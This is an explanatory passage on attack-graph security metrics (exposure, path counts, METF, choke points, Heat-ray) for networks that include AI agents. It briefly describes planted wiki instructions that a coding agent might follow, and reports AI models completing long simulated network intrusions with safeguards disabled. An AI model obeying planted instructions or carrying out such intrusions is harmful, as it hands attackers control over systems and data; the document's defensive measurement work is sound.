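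Suppose the example company's coding agent, C, starts consulting the wiki for instructions. Dan can edit the wiki, so a thief with Dan's password could plant instructions that C might follow. This adds an edge from the wiki to C. Dan's share rises from zero to 60%, and Dan gains a path to tier zero, even though Dan's permissions haven't changed.

Parisel calls this a screening method. A link shows that one agent could influence another, but the second agent might ignore what it reads. Where two agents can talk directly, Parisel assumes influence in both directions, because a reply can carry instructions as easily as a request can. The method scores each link by how far apart the agents' permissions lie in the company's structure and how sensitive the resources are. It drops links that score below a threshold set by whoever owns the company's security policy. A high threshold makes the graph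 easier to read, but it can understate the calculated reach, because dropping a link also removes any chain that runs through it.

People also widen each other's reach when they share an agent that, like H, runs on someone else's access. Without Mara's stored login, Alice, Bob and H would each score zero. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance professional in healthcare describes how sharing such an agent could expose patient records to a colleague without clearance.

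Delegation can be safer if an agent passes on only part of its own access. Muruaga defines an agent's maximal blast radius as the permitted resources whose individual risk weights fit within its remaining risk budget, and proves that this set can't grow when the agent delegates to a sub-agent. However many sub-agents the first agent creates, their combined set is no larger than its own. The proof requires software outside the AI model to narrow the permissions and carry the spent budget forward at each step. The set also excludes resources that can be reached only through the permitted ones. In the example graph, a sub-agent that may only write to the repository has one resource in its set, but it can use that access to reach D and the customer database.

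### Reading, writing, deleting and controlling

All the scores so far treat a resource as either reached or not. Suppose three more service accounts use the customer database. A reporting program can only read it, a sign-up form can only add records, and a clean-up job can only delete them. Each account scores 40%, the same as D, but a thief could use the first to leak every customer's details, the second to plant false records, and the third to wipe the database without seeing its contents.

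Someone with control of a system can also give others access to it. Mara administers payroll, so a thief acting as Mara could give other accounts access that might last after she changes her password.

The type of access also determines how far the search should go. C can write to the repository, and the deployment pipeline runs C's code with D's permissions. An account with read-only access couldn't change what the pipeline runs, so the search should stop at the repository, with a share of 20%, unless the code contained a password. If the graph recorded only "has access", the search would follow the edge to D anyway and report 60%.

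NetSPA blurred some of these differences. By default, it counted a host as compromised if the attacker could either log in to it or knock it out of service, and each host had one value for the worst loss of any kind. Lippmann and colleagues could analyze loss of service separately. Separating data theft from tampering was harder, because one of their attack categories covered both reading and changing files, and the available data wasn't detailed enough to split it.

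Permission settings in modern cloud services usually name the operation, so a company can often calculate separate shares for reading, writing, deleting and controlling, each with its own weights. Reading the customer database might deserve a weight of 10 because of privacy law, while deleting it deserves a 2 because the company makes a backup every night. Some scores for AI agents include a factor for whether anyone can undo the action.

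### The spread of scores across starting points

Managers often want one figure for the whole network, and the obvious choice is an average. Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, define a Blast-Radius Estimate of this kind. For each pair of machines i and j, they estimate P(i, j), the probability that an intruder who starts at i can take over j within a set number of steps. The estimate for a network of n machines is the average over all pairs, including each machine paired with itself:

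Blast-Radius Estimate = 100 × (sum of all P(i, j)) / n²

The method treats the first step as certain if a connection exists, then weights later steps by the type of connection. Remote-desktop access makes the next step likely, while a database connection usually doesn't. This improves on treating every connection as equally easy to use, and the resulting probabilities can never exceed what plain reachability allows. However, the method treats alternative routes as independent, so two routes with a 50% chance each give 75% together. If both depend on the same stolen password, the true chance may be only 50%. Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge this and suggest using the best single route as a lower bound.

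A bigger problem is that averaging can hide a dangerous credential. For example, two companies might have 100 credentials each. In one, every credential reaches 1% of the value. In the other, one credential reaches everything and the other 99 reach nothing. Both average 1%, but the theft of that one credential would be a disaster for the second company. Like exposure, the average falls when a company adds harmless accounts. Adding eight idle agents would halve the example company's average, from 60% to 30%.

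Robbins's 2018 chart shows how many other computers an intruder could compromise from each of the more than 12,000 computers in the sample database. The horizontal axis lists the computers, and the height at each one is its count. Robbins introduces the idea with a network of five computers that share one administrator password. Each has a height of four because an intruder could reach the other four from it.

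After deleting edges to simulate a repair, Robbins redrew the chart over the original and coloured the difference green to show how much of the network each repair had cut off and which machines could still reach many others. Robbins also shows before-and-after charts from a real organisation, where an intruder on any machine could at first reach every other machine. After four rounds of repairs, only a very small set of machines had a path to a domain administrator. The example illustrates what the chart can reveal, but it comes from one unnamed organisation and may not predict what repairs will achieve elsewhere.

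The vertical axis is logarithmic, and Robbins warns that this compresses the chart at higher values. If the axis starts at 1, halving a machine's reach from 12,000 to 6,000 lowers its height on the chart by only about 7%. Large improvements can therefore look small, and the green area isn't proportional to the number of paths removed.

Where there isn't room for a chart, a company can convey most of the information by reporting the highest score, the number of credentials above some threshold, and the names of those credentials. Heat-ray, a research system for cutting attack paths, counted the machines that could reach more than 1,000 others. The example company could report that four of its eight credentials reach 80% of the value, and that one of the four belongs to an AI agent.

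### Blast radius in Microsoft's products

Microsoft uses the term for several related calculations. In BarHadad's queries, the blast-radius score counts the distinct targets that a starting point can reach. The analyst chooses which targets to include, such as key vaults and virtual machines that are critical or hold sensitive data. A weighted version counts each target once for every chosen label it has, so a target that is both critical and sensitive counts as two. If payroll and the customer database had both labels and the repository had only the critical one, Alice would score 4 and Carol 3. This score is easy to calculate, but it can't show that one database is worth fifty times as much as another.

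Microsoft's documentation for Defender, its portal for investigating attacks, describes a feature called blast radius analysis. An investigator selects an account or machine in an incident, and the portal draws the possible paths from it to targets the organisation has marked as critical. The graph first shows the eight top-rated paths, and a side panel lists all the targets found. This map and list, with no single score, suit someone in the middle of an investigation.

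AI agents can run similar searches. Microsoft's documentation for Sentinel, its security data platform, lists two tools, both in preview. `find_blastradius` follows paths from a named account or machine towards critical assets, and `find_exposure_perimeter` lists the connections coming in. Microsoft also uses "blast radius" for AI agents running on employees' computers. It maps each agent it discovers to the device, the identity associated with that device, the tool servers the agent is connected to and the cloud resources the identity can reach. An agent with few permissions of its own can therefore have a wide blast radius, as H does in the example.

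The Defender feature can return an empty result even when an account can reach other systems. It omits any target that nobody has marked as critical, and it shows only what the investigator has permission to see, so two people can get different blast radii for the same account. It also searches at most seven edges overall, with lower limits of five in the cloud, five on a company's own network and three in environments that combine the two. Microsoft therefore calls the result an approximation of the full reach of an attack.

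In the example graph, a three-edge limit would cut Alice's share from 80% to 40%, because the customer database is four edges away. It would also hide Alice's path to T, which is just as far. The agent H is one edge closer to both, so it would keep its 80% share and its path to tier zero. Alice would then appear half as dangerous as H, even though Alice can fully control it.

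## Path length and number of paths

Exposure counts Alice and the deploy account D equally, although Alice is four edges from the administrator role T and D is only one. Measures of path length and path count are meant to capture this difference and estimate how much work an intruder would have to do.

### Four ways to summarise a set of paths

Idika and Bhargava start by listing every path from an attacker's starting point to a target. They measure a path's length by the number of exploits, or individual attacks, that an intruder has to carry out one after another. In the example graph, that is the number of edges.

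| Measure | Calculation | Question it tries to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | Length of the shortest path on the list | What is the least effort an attack could take? |
| Number of paths | Count of the paths on the list | How many ways can an attacker succeed? |
| Mean of path lengths | Total length / number of paths | How much effort does an attack typically take? |
| Normalised mean | Mean of path lengths / number of paths | How much effort is typical, given the number of ways to succeed? |

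A network with fewer paths counts as safer, as does one with a higher value on any of the other three measures.

Alice has one path to T, so her shortest path, mean and normalised mean are all 4. If the company also lets her give tasks to the coding agent C, she gains a second path, Alice → C → repository → D → T, which also has four edges. Her shortest path and mean stay at 4 even though she now has two ways to take over the company. The number of paths rises to 2 and the normalised mean falls to 2.

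Counting exploits ignores how hard each one is. Idika and Bhargava defend the count as a lower bound, since an intruder on a path of three exploits has to carry out at least three. They object to adding up difficulty ratings instead, because such ratings only rank flaws. A flaw rated 8 isn't necessarily twice as hard to exploit as one rated 4, so the total has no clear meaning.

### Seven direct routes against one

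Idika and Bhargava's main example compares two networks. In the first, an intruder can reach the target by seven routes of one exploit each. In the second, only one route is that short, and every other route requires the intruder to take over at least one other machine first. The first network is easier to attack, but the shortest path length is 1 in both. If the second network gradually became like the first, its shortest path length would stay the same.

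Counting paths doesn't separate the two networks either, because each has seven (Idika 2010, *Characterizing and Aggregating Attack Graph-based Security Metrics*). Mean path length does separate them, at 1 for the first network and about 2.5 for the second. But if a defender closes six of the first network's seven direct paths, its mean is still 1.

Dividing by the number of paths fixes this. The first network's normalised mean is 1/7, or 0.14, and it rises to 1 when the defender closes the six routes. The second network scores 0.35, so the measure also ranks the original pair correctly.

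The normalised mean fails in other cases. A network with a single path of length 2 scores 2. Adding a path of length 10 raises the mean to 6, and dividing by two paths gives 3. The higher score indicates an improvement, even though the intruder can still use the short path and now has another option.

This can easily happen. If a network has k paths with a mean length of m, its score is m / k. Adding a path of length L changes the score to (km + L) / (k + 1)², which is higher than before whenever L is greater than (2 + 1/k) × m. For a network with one path of length 2, the threshold is 6. On a network with many paths, a new path only has to be slightly more than twice as long as the average to count as a security improvement.

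A network with more flaws can also score better on shortest path, sometimes rightly. Idika and Bhargava describe a web server whose administration page is open to anyone who guesses its address. A second server has the same weakness but puts the page behind a login, which has its own flaw. The second server is the better choice despite having more flaws, because an intruder has to exploit both. Its extra flaw lengthens the only route, unlike the path of length 10, which added a new one.

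### How quickly the count grows

Idika tested the measures on simulated networks containing an attacker, three intermediate machines and a target. In the simplest layout, every machine could connect to every other. Idika added vulnerabilities one at a time until the target and each intermediate machine had four. The shortest path never changed, but the number of paths rose from 1 to 500.

The number of paths is the product of the attacker's options at each machine. At each of the three intermediate machines, the attacker can use any of four vulnerabilities or skip the machine, which makes five options. The target can't be skipped, so there are only four options there. The total is 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 paths.

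The mean path length also rose, because the new vulnerabilities created detours. Idika calls it clearly erroneous to read this rise as better security. The normalised mean fell, as it should, but once the networks were full of vulnerabilities, it was nearly the same for the open layout as for one with two layers of firewall.

Loops also complicate the count. If two machines can each be used to take over the other, an intruder could go back and forth forever, making the number of paths infinite. Software has to break these loops, and the count depends on the rule it uses, so two tools could report different counts for the same network. With one vulnerability on each machine, Idika's method finds 8 paths in the open layout. Counting every route that visits no machine twice gives 16, because the intruder can take the intermediate machines in any order.

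The measures can also contradict each other. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (Salayma, 2023) models a patient who walks into a clinic with a phone that connects to nearby devices. On the first floor, the phone has eight paths to the clinic's database, the shortest with six edges. On the second floor it has only two paths, but one of them has four edges. The second floor is therefore more dangerous when measured by shortest path, but less dangerous when measured by number of paths.

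Idika and Bhargava propose settling such conflicts by deciding in advance which measure matters most, or by taking a majority vote among the shortest path, the number of paths and the normalised mean. In a test on a million pairs of randomly generated graphs, their procedure chose one graph over the other in 99.9% of cases when it used all three measures, and in 48.4% when it used only the shortest path and the number of paths.

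Random graphs offer no correct answer to check against, so picking a winner can't show that the procedure picked the right one. The votes are also less independent than they look. In Idika's results, the number of paths and the normalised mean agreed in 99% of comparisons when the procedure used those two. This is to be expected, because the normalised mean divides by the number of paths, and the random graphs mostly had similar average lengths. A majority vote that includes both metrics therefore effectively counts the number of paths twice.

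### The average distance to tier zero

A security team may want one figure for the whole network instead of one for each starting point. A natural choice is the average length of the shortest path from each exposed principal to tier zero. In the example graph, D is one edge from tier zero, and Alice, Bob and Carol are each four edges away. The average over all seven exposed principals is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 7 = 3.

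Now the company stops Alice and Bob from sending requests to the helpdesk agent. Neither can reach T any more, and exposure falls from 87.5% to 62.5%. The average distance for the remaining five principals falls to 13 / 5 = 2.6, because Alice and Bob were farther away than most and no longer count. This makes tier zero appear closer to attackers, although the change only removed two accounts' paths and left everyone else's the same.

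Conversely, a harmful change can raise the average distance. If C starts taking instructions from the wiki, as in the earlier example, Dan gains a path of five edges. Every principal is now exposed, yet the average distance rises from 3 to 3.25.

Dividing by the number of paths happens to correct both cases, because each exposed principal has exactly one path. A simpler remedy is to count the principals within each distance of T. In the original graph, one principal is within one edge, two are within two, four are within three and seven are within four. After the company cuts off Alice and Bob, the last count drops to five and the others stay the same. Removing an edge can never increase any of these counts, so a repair that removes access can't make exposure appear to grow.

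The third of Robbins's 2018 queries calculates the average path length and rounds the result down to a whole number, so 3.9 becomes 3. It averages over every type of node with a path to Domain Admins, including groups and computers. In the example graph, it would include the repository, which is two edges from T. The average would be 2.875 before the company cut off Alice and Bob and 2.5 afterwards, but the query would print 2 both times.

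### Mean Effort To security Failure

Path length counts every edge equally, regardless of difficulty. Suppose Alice's and Carol's paths both have four edges. Each step on Alice's path takes an hour, so her path takes four hours. Carol's path includes a code change that waits 40 hours for a colleague's approval, and her other three steps take an hour each, so her path takes 43 hours.

Ortalo and colleagues use a measure that takes such differences into account, called Mean Effort To security Failure, or METF. "Effort" combines things such as the attacker's time, skill and computing power. Each edge has a success rate, λ, and the probability that an attack on it succeeds before the intruder has spent effort e is:

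P(e) = 1 − exp(−λe)

An attack along an edge with rate λ takes 1/λ units of effort on average, so an edge with a rate of 0.1 takes 10 units. If only one path leads to the target, the mean effort to security failure (METF) is the sum of 1/λ over that path's edges. A higher METF means a safer target.

When there are several paths, the result depends on how the intruder chooses between them. The simplest assumption is that the intruder takes the easiest path. Ortalo and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because the intruder would need a map of the whole graph, and drawing it would require already having every privilege in the graph, which would make the map unnecessary. The objection is weaker now that intruders can map much of a network from inside with BloodHound, which Robbins calls a great tool for attackers.

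They therefore model two intruders who discover the graph as they go. The memoryless intruder considers only the attacks available from the node just reached and never turns back. The intruder with total memory also remembers the untried attacks from earlier nodes and can return to them.

Suppose the only path to a target runs through node P, and each of its two edges has a rate of 0.1, which means an average effort of 10. METF is then 10 + 10 = 20 for either intruder. Now suppose a second path opens through node Q. Its first edge also has a rate of 0.1, but its second has a rate of 0.001, which means an average effort of 1,000.

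The memoryless intruder begins with two possible attacks whose rates add up to 0.2, so the first success takes 5 units on average. Half the time it leads to P, and the target takes another 10. The other half it leads to Q, and the intruder is stuck with the edge that takes 1,000:

5 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 1,000 = 510

Adding a way in has made the target look about 25 times safer.

The intruder with total memory can leave Q and go back to try P. If the first success leads to P, the target takes another 9.95 units on average. If it leads to Q, the target takes another 19.70, nearly always by way of P:

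5 + ½ × 9.95 + ½ × 19.70 ≈ 19.83

This is slightly less than the original 20. Ortalo and colleagues report that in this model an extra path always lowers METF, as it should if METF measures security.

That good behaviour depends on adding the rates, which assumes that the intruder works on every available attack at once, at full strength on each. In this example, the intruder always has two attacks available. Someone who divided their effort equally between them would progress at half the speed and need about 39.7 units, nearly twice as much as before the second path opened. The assumption is unrealistic for one person but more plausible for software, which can run many copies of itself.

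### Thirteen months on a working network

Ortalo and colleagues tested these measures at LAAS, a French research laboratory, on a network of more than a hundred workstations with about 700 users. From June 1995 to July 1996, their software scanned the shared file system daily for 13 common types of vulnerability and built a new graph each time, 385 in total. The researchers did not ask anyone to fix the vulnerabilities they found.

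Each graph started from an "insider" with the minimum privileges of any registered user. One target was root, the account with full control of a Unix system, and the other was the group of system administrators. The researchers sorted attacks into four levels of difficulty, with success rates from 0.1 down to 0.0001. They admit that the levels they assigned were rather arbitrary, which matters because moving an attack one level changes its average effort tenfold.

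The shortest path, measured by effort, showed the easiest way in, but it changed too rarely for daily monitoring: only three times in 13 months, once for root and twice for the administrators' group. The number of paths raised many alarms about changes that barely affected the effort of an attack. The table shows how some network changes affected the measures.

| Change on the network | Target | Number of paths | METF, memoryless | METF, total memory |
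|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's settings give nearly 600 others a means of attack | Administrators' group | +3,445 | +108% | Not computable |
| Anyone can edit one user's list of trusted logins | Root | +2 | −8% | −27% |
| The same change | Administrators' group | +1 | +13% | −5% |
| One user's password becomes guessable | Administrators' group | +37 | Under 0.5% | Not computable |
| Everyone gains several direct attacks on root, and other weaknesses open and close | Root | 0 | −98% | −98% |

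In the last case, the effort needed to take over the whole system fell by 98% while the number of paths stayed the same. A team that tracked only the path count would have missed one of the worst days of the experiment. The guessable password, by contrast, added 37 paths but barely changed the effort needed.

Memoryless METF rose by 108% when one user's settings exposed the administrators' group to attack through almost everyone else's account. The new paths were all longer than the old ones, so the model's intruder was more likely to take a slow one. Ortalo and colleagues still found memoryless METF useful, provided that administrators investigated every large increase or decrease.

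The total-memory version behaved best. When the software could calculate it, it fell every time security got worse. But the calculation became too complex when there were many paths, so the figure was often unavailable when administrators would have needed it most. The researchers list 25 notable changes from 30 January 1996 onwards and have no total-memory figure for the administrators' group for any of them.

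Idika and Bhargava later defended the number of paths as useful for real-time monitoring because it can detect small changes that the shortest path misses. Ortalo and colleagues partly agree, saying that a dramatic jump in the count signals the need for a thorough check. The count is a reasonable prompt to investigate, but the 98% fall shows that a steady count is not reassuring.

Ortalo and colleagues checked whether each measure moved in a sensible direction after a known change. This test is useful, but it relies on the researchers' own view of what is sensible, and it does not establish that METF predicts real break-ins. They did not expect to validate METF directly, because real attacks were too rare to compare with the figures. They also ruled out hiring a team to attack the network, because such attacks might not resemble real ones, and an accurate result would require many attacks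 on an unchanging system, whereas this network kept changing.

### What counts as one step

Even without effort levels, path length depends on how the analyst builds the graph. In the example, H acts as Mara through a stored connection, which the graph shows as one edge. Another analyst might make the connection a node, with one edge from H to it and another from it to Mara. Alice's path would then have five edges instead of four, and the average distance to T would rise from 3 to about 3.4, though nothing in the company had changed.

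BloodHound automatically adds composite edges such as DCSync, which SpecterOps uses to condense several relationships into one. A single edge can therefore represent one group membership or several permissions that an intruder has to combine.

Researchers also measure path length differently. Idika and Bhargava count only exploits, while Salayma also counts the conditions between them, such as having a user account on a particular machine. The same attack can have a much longer path in Salayma's study as a result. Path lengths are comparable only when they come from the same version of the same software with the same settings.

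### When software follows the path

Path length is a better guide to an intruder's effort when each step takes real work. For an AI agent, another step may be just another command. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how well agents handle long attacks on simulated networks. SpecterOps helped design and build some of those networks, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

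The best-known of the simulations takes 32 steps, from first exploring a company network to controlling all of it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on it, released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the oldest model completed 1.7 steps on average and the newest completed 9.8. Raising the limit tenfold improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

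Steps can take different amounts of work, even on one path in one simulation. The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. A human expert would need about six hours for those steps and an estimated 14 hours for the whole attack. The remaining ten steps would therefore take around eight hours, an average of 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for the first 22.

Later models completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts in April 2026 and averaged 22 steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, did so in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*.

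By December the AI Security Institute had a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the target. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit the public versions' help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

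Mythos Preview completed a 32-step path 30% of the time. If every step was equally hard and independent of the others, it must have succeeded at about 96% of individual steps. At that rate, it would complete Alice's four-edge path 86% of the time and D's one-edge path 96% of the time, so by this rough estimate the three extra edges provide little protection.

Real steps are less uniform than this. The same calculation predicts an average of 18 completed steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22, so its failures probably came disproportionately late in the attack. An intruder can also try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and nobody interferes, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

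In practice, defenders might try to stop an intruder. Salayma gives two reasons to expect intruders to prefer short paths: they want to save effort, and each step risks detection. Cheap software undermines the first reason, but each step still risks detection. The April simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alerts. No security team was watching in the December test either. Both tests therefore measured whether agents can complete a long path when nobody tries to stop them.

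Suppose defenders have a 10% chance of catching an intruder at each edge. An agent that never makes a technical mistake would get from D to T unnoticed 90% of the time, from Alice to T 66% of the time, and through a 32-step path only about 3% of the time. Path length therefore matters again, provided that defenders respond before the attack finishes, so an alert read the next morning would be too late for an attack that takes five hours.

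Defenders watch some edges more closely than others, so the chance of detection should vary from edge to edge. If d is the chance of detection on an edge, the company can give that edge a weight of −ln(1 − d), where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding the weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying the chances of going unnoticed at each step, so an intruder is most likely to complete the path with the lowest total weight unseen. Suppose the company adds an alarm that catches nine out of ten attempts by D to assume the administrator role, and the chance of detection on the other edges stays at 10%. Alice's chance of reaching T unnoticed falls from 66% to about 7%, although her path still has four edges.

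Estimates of the effort each attack step takes need evidence. In the 1990s, Ortalo and colleagues at LAAS thought it impractical to collect this evidence by repeatedly attacking a stable system. AI agents may make it easier. A company could build a copy of its network, keep it unchanged, and have an agent attack it dozens of times, at roughly $50 a run, while the security team tries to detect it. The agent still might not attack the way a real intruder does, which was the researchers' other concern.

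## Choke points: where paths concentrate

In the example graph, every path to the administrator role T ends with the edge from the deploy account D, so removing that edge alone brings exposure to zero. Security teams call an edge or node that many paths pass through a choke point. They look for choke points because every repair takes work. Zhang, Ward and Nguyen (2024) note in *Practical Anytime Algorithms for Judicious Partitioning of Active Directory Attack Graphs* that IT staff check each proposed removal by hand, often for days or weeks, to make sure it won't disrupt normal operations.

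Dark Reading's *Why Choke-Point Analysis Is Essential in Active Directory Security* describes choke points as users or systems that "most or all" attack paths pass through. The difference between most and all matters because, if only most paths pass through a choke point, an intruder blocked there can still take another.

### Four measures with one name

The term "choke point" is used for at least four measures. Betweenness is the number of shortest paths that pass through a node or edge. A dominator is a node that lies on every path from a given starting point to the target. A minimum cut is the smallest set of edges whose removal separates all the starting points from the target. Some tools use a fourth measure, which ranks only the edges that cross into tier zero, by how many principals control or can reach each edge's starting node.

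The table shows these measures for the example graph and for a version in which the company has also given Mara the administrator role directly. Betweenness here counts only shortest paths from principals to T.

| Measure | Original graph | With an added edge from Mara to T |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | D → T is on 7 shortest paths | Mara → T is on 4, D → T is on 3 |
| Dominators | D is on every path from the other 6 exposed principals | Mara is on every path from Alice, Bob and H; D is on every path from Carol and C |
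| Minimum cut | D → T | Mara → T and D → T together |
| Edges into tier zero | D → T, with 7 principals behind it | D → T, with 7; Mara → T, with 4 |

In the original graph, all four measures point to D. With the added edge, betweenness ranks Mara → T first, but removing that edge alone disconnects nobody, because Mara can still reach T through D. Removing D → T alone disconnects Carol, C and D, which lowers exposure to 50%. The company has to remove both edges to bring exposure to zero.

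Robbins deleted the account USER99 from a sample network without cutting anyone off. Slightly longer paths had been there all along, but BloodHound was displaying only the shortest ones. USER99 was therefore a choke point only in the sense of betweenness.

Displaying every path isn't a practical alternative. Robbins warns that the query would probably never finish, and even a graph of one user's paths of up to five edges was unreadable. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) reports that two open-source tools, GoodHound and PlumHound, rank edges by the number of shortest paths that cross them. Their rankings can therefore put an account like USER99 at the top.

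A company can check for a dominator without listing paths by deleting the node from a copy of the graph and repeating the backward search from tier zero. The principals that lose all their paths to tier zero are the ones the node dominated.

Software can also find a minimum cut quickly, even on a large graph. By a standard theorem, the number of edges in the cut equals the largest number of paths that share no edges. With the added edge from Mara, the paths Alice → H → Mara → T and Carol → C → repository → D → T share no edges, so removing one edge can't close both. But a minimum cut blocks every path only if the company removes all of its edges. If it contains 300 edges and the company can remove only 20, the cut doesn't show which 20 would help most.

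### The last edge into tier zero

In a SpecterOps patent, *System and Method for Continuous Collection, Analysis and Reporting of Attack Paths*, Robbins, Vazarkar and Hopper (2022) compare a network's most critical assets to the island of Manhattan. A defender can't guard every road in the United States, so they should concentrate on the bridges and tunnels onto the island, starting with the one that gives access to the most people. The patent's example is the Lincoln Tunnel rather than the Brooklyn Bridge, because the tunnel connects Manhattan to 99% of the country and the bridge connects it to Long Island.

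The comparison also shows the method's weakness. Closing the Lincoln Tunnel wouldn't keep the rest of the country out of Manhattan, because drivers in New Jersey could use the Holland Tunnel or the George Washington Bridge. Nearly the same people can reach Manhattan through each of the three crossings.

The number of principals behind an edge is an upper limit on how many its removal can disconnect. A company might have ten edges into tier zero, each with 90% of its principals behind it. Closing nine could still leave exposure at 90%, through the tenth. Closing all ten would reduce exposure to zero, because every path has to cross one of them.

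Ngo describes a broader version of BloodHound's score that covers any edge on a route to tier zero, and notes that SpecterOps hasn't disclosed the full method. SpecterOps' *Attack Paths* calls each finding a "high-value remediation point", but closing one may take more than one change because it can include several paths through different intermediate nodes.

### The best k removals

A direct way to measure concentration is to calculate how far exposure falls when the company removes the best k edges:

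concentration(k) = current exposure − lowest exposure possible after removing k edges

In the original example graph, concentration(1) is 87.5 percentage points, since removing D → T eliminates all exposure. But D has to make changes that require administrator rights, so the company may be unable to remove that edge. The best single removal is then Mara → D, which cuts off Alice, Bob, H and Mara and leaves three of the eight principals exposed, or 37.5%. Removing repository → D as well leaves only D exposed, or 12.5%. With D → T kept, concentration(1) is therefore 50 points and concentration(2) is 75. A published figure needs to come with a list of the edges counted as removable.

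A network has choke points if removing a few edges sharply reduces exposure. When exposure barely changes, paths are spread over many edges, and the company may do better with a broad policy change than a list of repairs.

The value of removing an edge can also depend on what else the company removes. Suppose the company lets the helpdesk agent H write to the repository to correct the help pages stored there. This adds the edge H → repository and gives Alice, Bob and H a second route to T.

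| Edges removed | Principals that can still reach T | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 87.5% |
| Mara → D | 6 | 75% |
| repository → D | 5 | 62.5% |
| Both | 1 | 12.5% |

Removing Mara → D alone disconnects one principal, and removing repository → D alone disconnects two. Removing both disconnects six, because Alice, Bob and H lose access only when both routes are closed. A ranking that tests edges one at a time therefore undervalues this pair. Adding up the principals behind each edge overvalues it. Four principals are behind Mara → D and five are behind repository → D, which gives a total of nine, although only seven principals are exposed.

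One shortcut is to remove the best single edge, recalculate, and repeat. In this example, the result depends on how the company breaks a tie. With D → T off limits, removing C → repository disconnects Carol and C, which ties it with removing repository → D as the best first step. If the company removes C → repository first, its best second removal leaves four principals exposed, compared with only one if it starts with repository → D.

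*Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the shortcut of repeatedly removing the best single edge fails even without bad luck. Three entry points lead to a single node, which has two equally short routes onward to the administrator account. The defender can remove two edges, but not the last edge of either route. Closing one onward route stops no attacks because the intruder can take the other, while cutting off one entry point stops a third of them. A defender who twice picks the best single edge therefore cuts off two entry points and leaves the third open. Closing both onward routes would have stopped every attack.

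Guo and colleagues note that the shortcut gives the best answer when the graph is a tree, with only one way onward from each node. The original example graph is such a tree if we count only the edges that lead to T, but the edge H → repository breaks the pattern. The researchers expect Windows networks to be close to trees because access tends to follow the organisation chart, with exceptions such as a human resources computer that needs data from marketing.

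### Heat-ray

*Heat-ray*, a 2009 Microsoft paper by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, tested repeated cutting on data from a real organisation. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts, 62,725 security groups and about 4.5 million edges of four types. A machine had an edge to every account that had logged in to it, and an account had an edge to every group it belonged to. Accounts and groups also had edges to the machines they could administer.

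Heat-ray has no tier zero. Dunagan and colleagues wanted to stop an intruder on one machine from spreading to thousands of others, including ordinary desktops, so they looked for small sets of edges whose removal would split the network into large parts. Computer scientists call this the sparsest cut problem. The aim is to minimise:

total cost of the removed edges / number of pairs of machines separated

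A pair of machines is separated if an intruder on the first can no longer reach the second, and each direction counts as its own pair. Suppose a network has 1,000 machines and every edge has a weight of 1. Removing one edge might protect a single machine from the other 999, for a ratio of 1/999, or about 0.001. Removing ten edges might stop one half of the network from reaching the other half. This separates 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs, for a ratio of 10/250,000, or 0.00004. The second option takes more work but separates far more pairs per edge removed.

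Solving the problem exactly takes too long on a graph this large, so Heat-ray estimates each edge's benefit by sampling shortest paths and counting how many cross it, which is essentially betweenness. It partly avoids the USER99 problem by working in rounds. After an administrator accepts some removals, Heat-ray resamples the altered graph, where the detours have become the shortest paths.

In each round, Heat-ray presents the administrator with 900 proposals to remove either a single edge or a group of edges, such as all of a security group's administrator rights. The administrator can accept a proposal, refuse it or give no opinion. Heat-ray treats a refusal as evidence that the burden of removing the edge outweighs the benefit, and an acceptance as evidence of the opposite. It then estimates the burden of removing every other edge with a support vector machine, a standard machine-learning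 method for sorting items into two classes.

The estimate uses 12 features, such as how many machines have edges leading to the starting node of the edge being assessed. In the test, Heat-ray learned that administrator rights held by individual accounts were harder to remove than logins or those held by groups.

Dunagan and colleagues measured the results by sampling 1,000 machines and counting those from which an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others. They also tried simpler rankings based on local properties, such as how many members a group has.

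| Changes made | Machines, out of 1,000, that could reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |
| Local ranking of security groups | 503 |
| Local ranking of accounts | 776 |
| Both local rankings | 240 |

The first round halved the number with only 78 changes. Nine of them removed administrator rights from large groups, some with thousands of members. The other 69 fixed automated scripts that logged in to many machines with a powerful account, leaving its credentials where an intruder on any of those machines could steal them.

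Over ten rounds, 1,745 of the 9,000 proposals were implementable, meaning that people could still do their jobs afterwards. The researchers judged this themselves, using guidelines they had developed with administrators. The whole exercise took less than three hours. Learning from refusals made more difference in later rounds, when good cuts were harder to find. A version that gave every edge the same weight left 2.6% more of the dangerous machines on average in the first two rounds, and 21.4% more over the next six.

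The local ranking of groups multiplied each group's members by the machines it could administer. The account ranking multiplied the machines where an account logged in by the machines it could administer. The group ranking identified 167 groups whose rights the organisation could remove, compared with Heat-ray's 160, but did much less to contain an intruder. Even together, the two rankings left almost six times as many dangerous machines as Heat-ray did. They made 6,000 proposals in total, compared with Heat-ray's 9,000, which may explain part of the gap.

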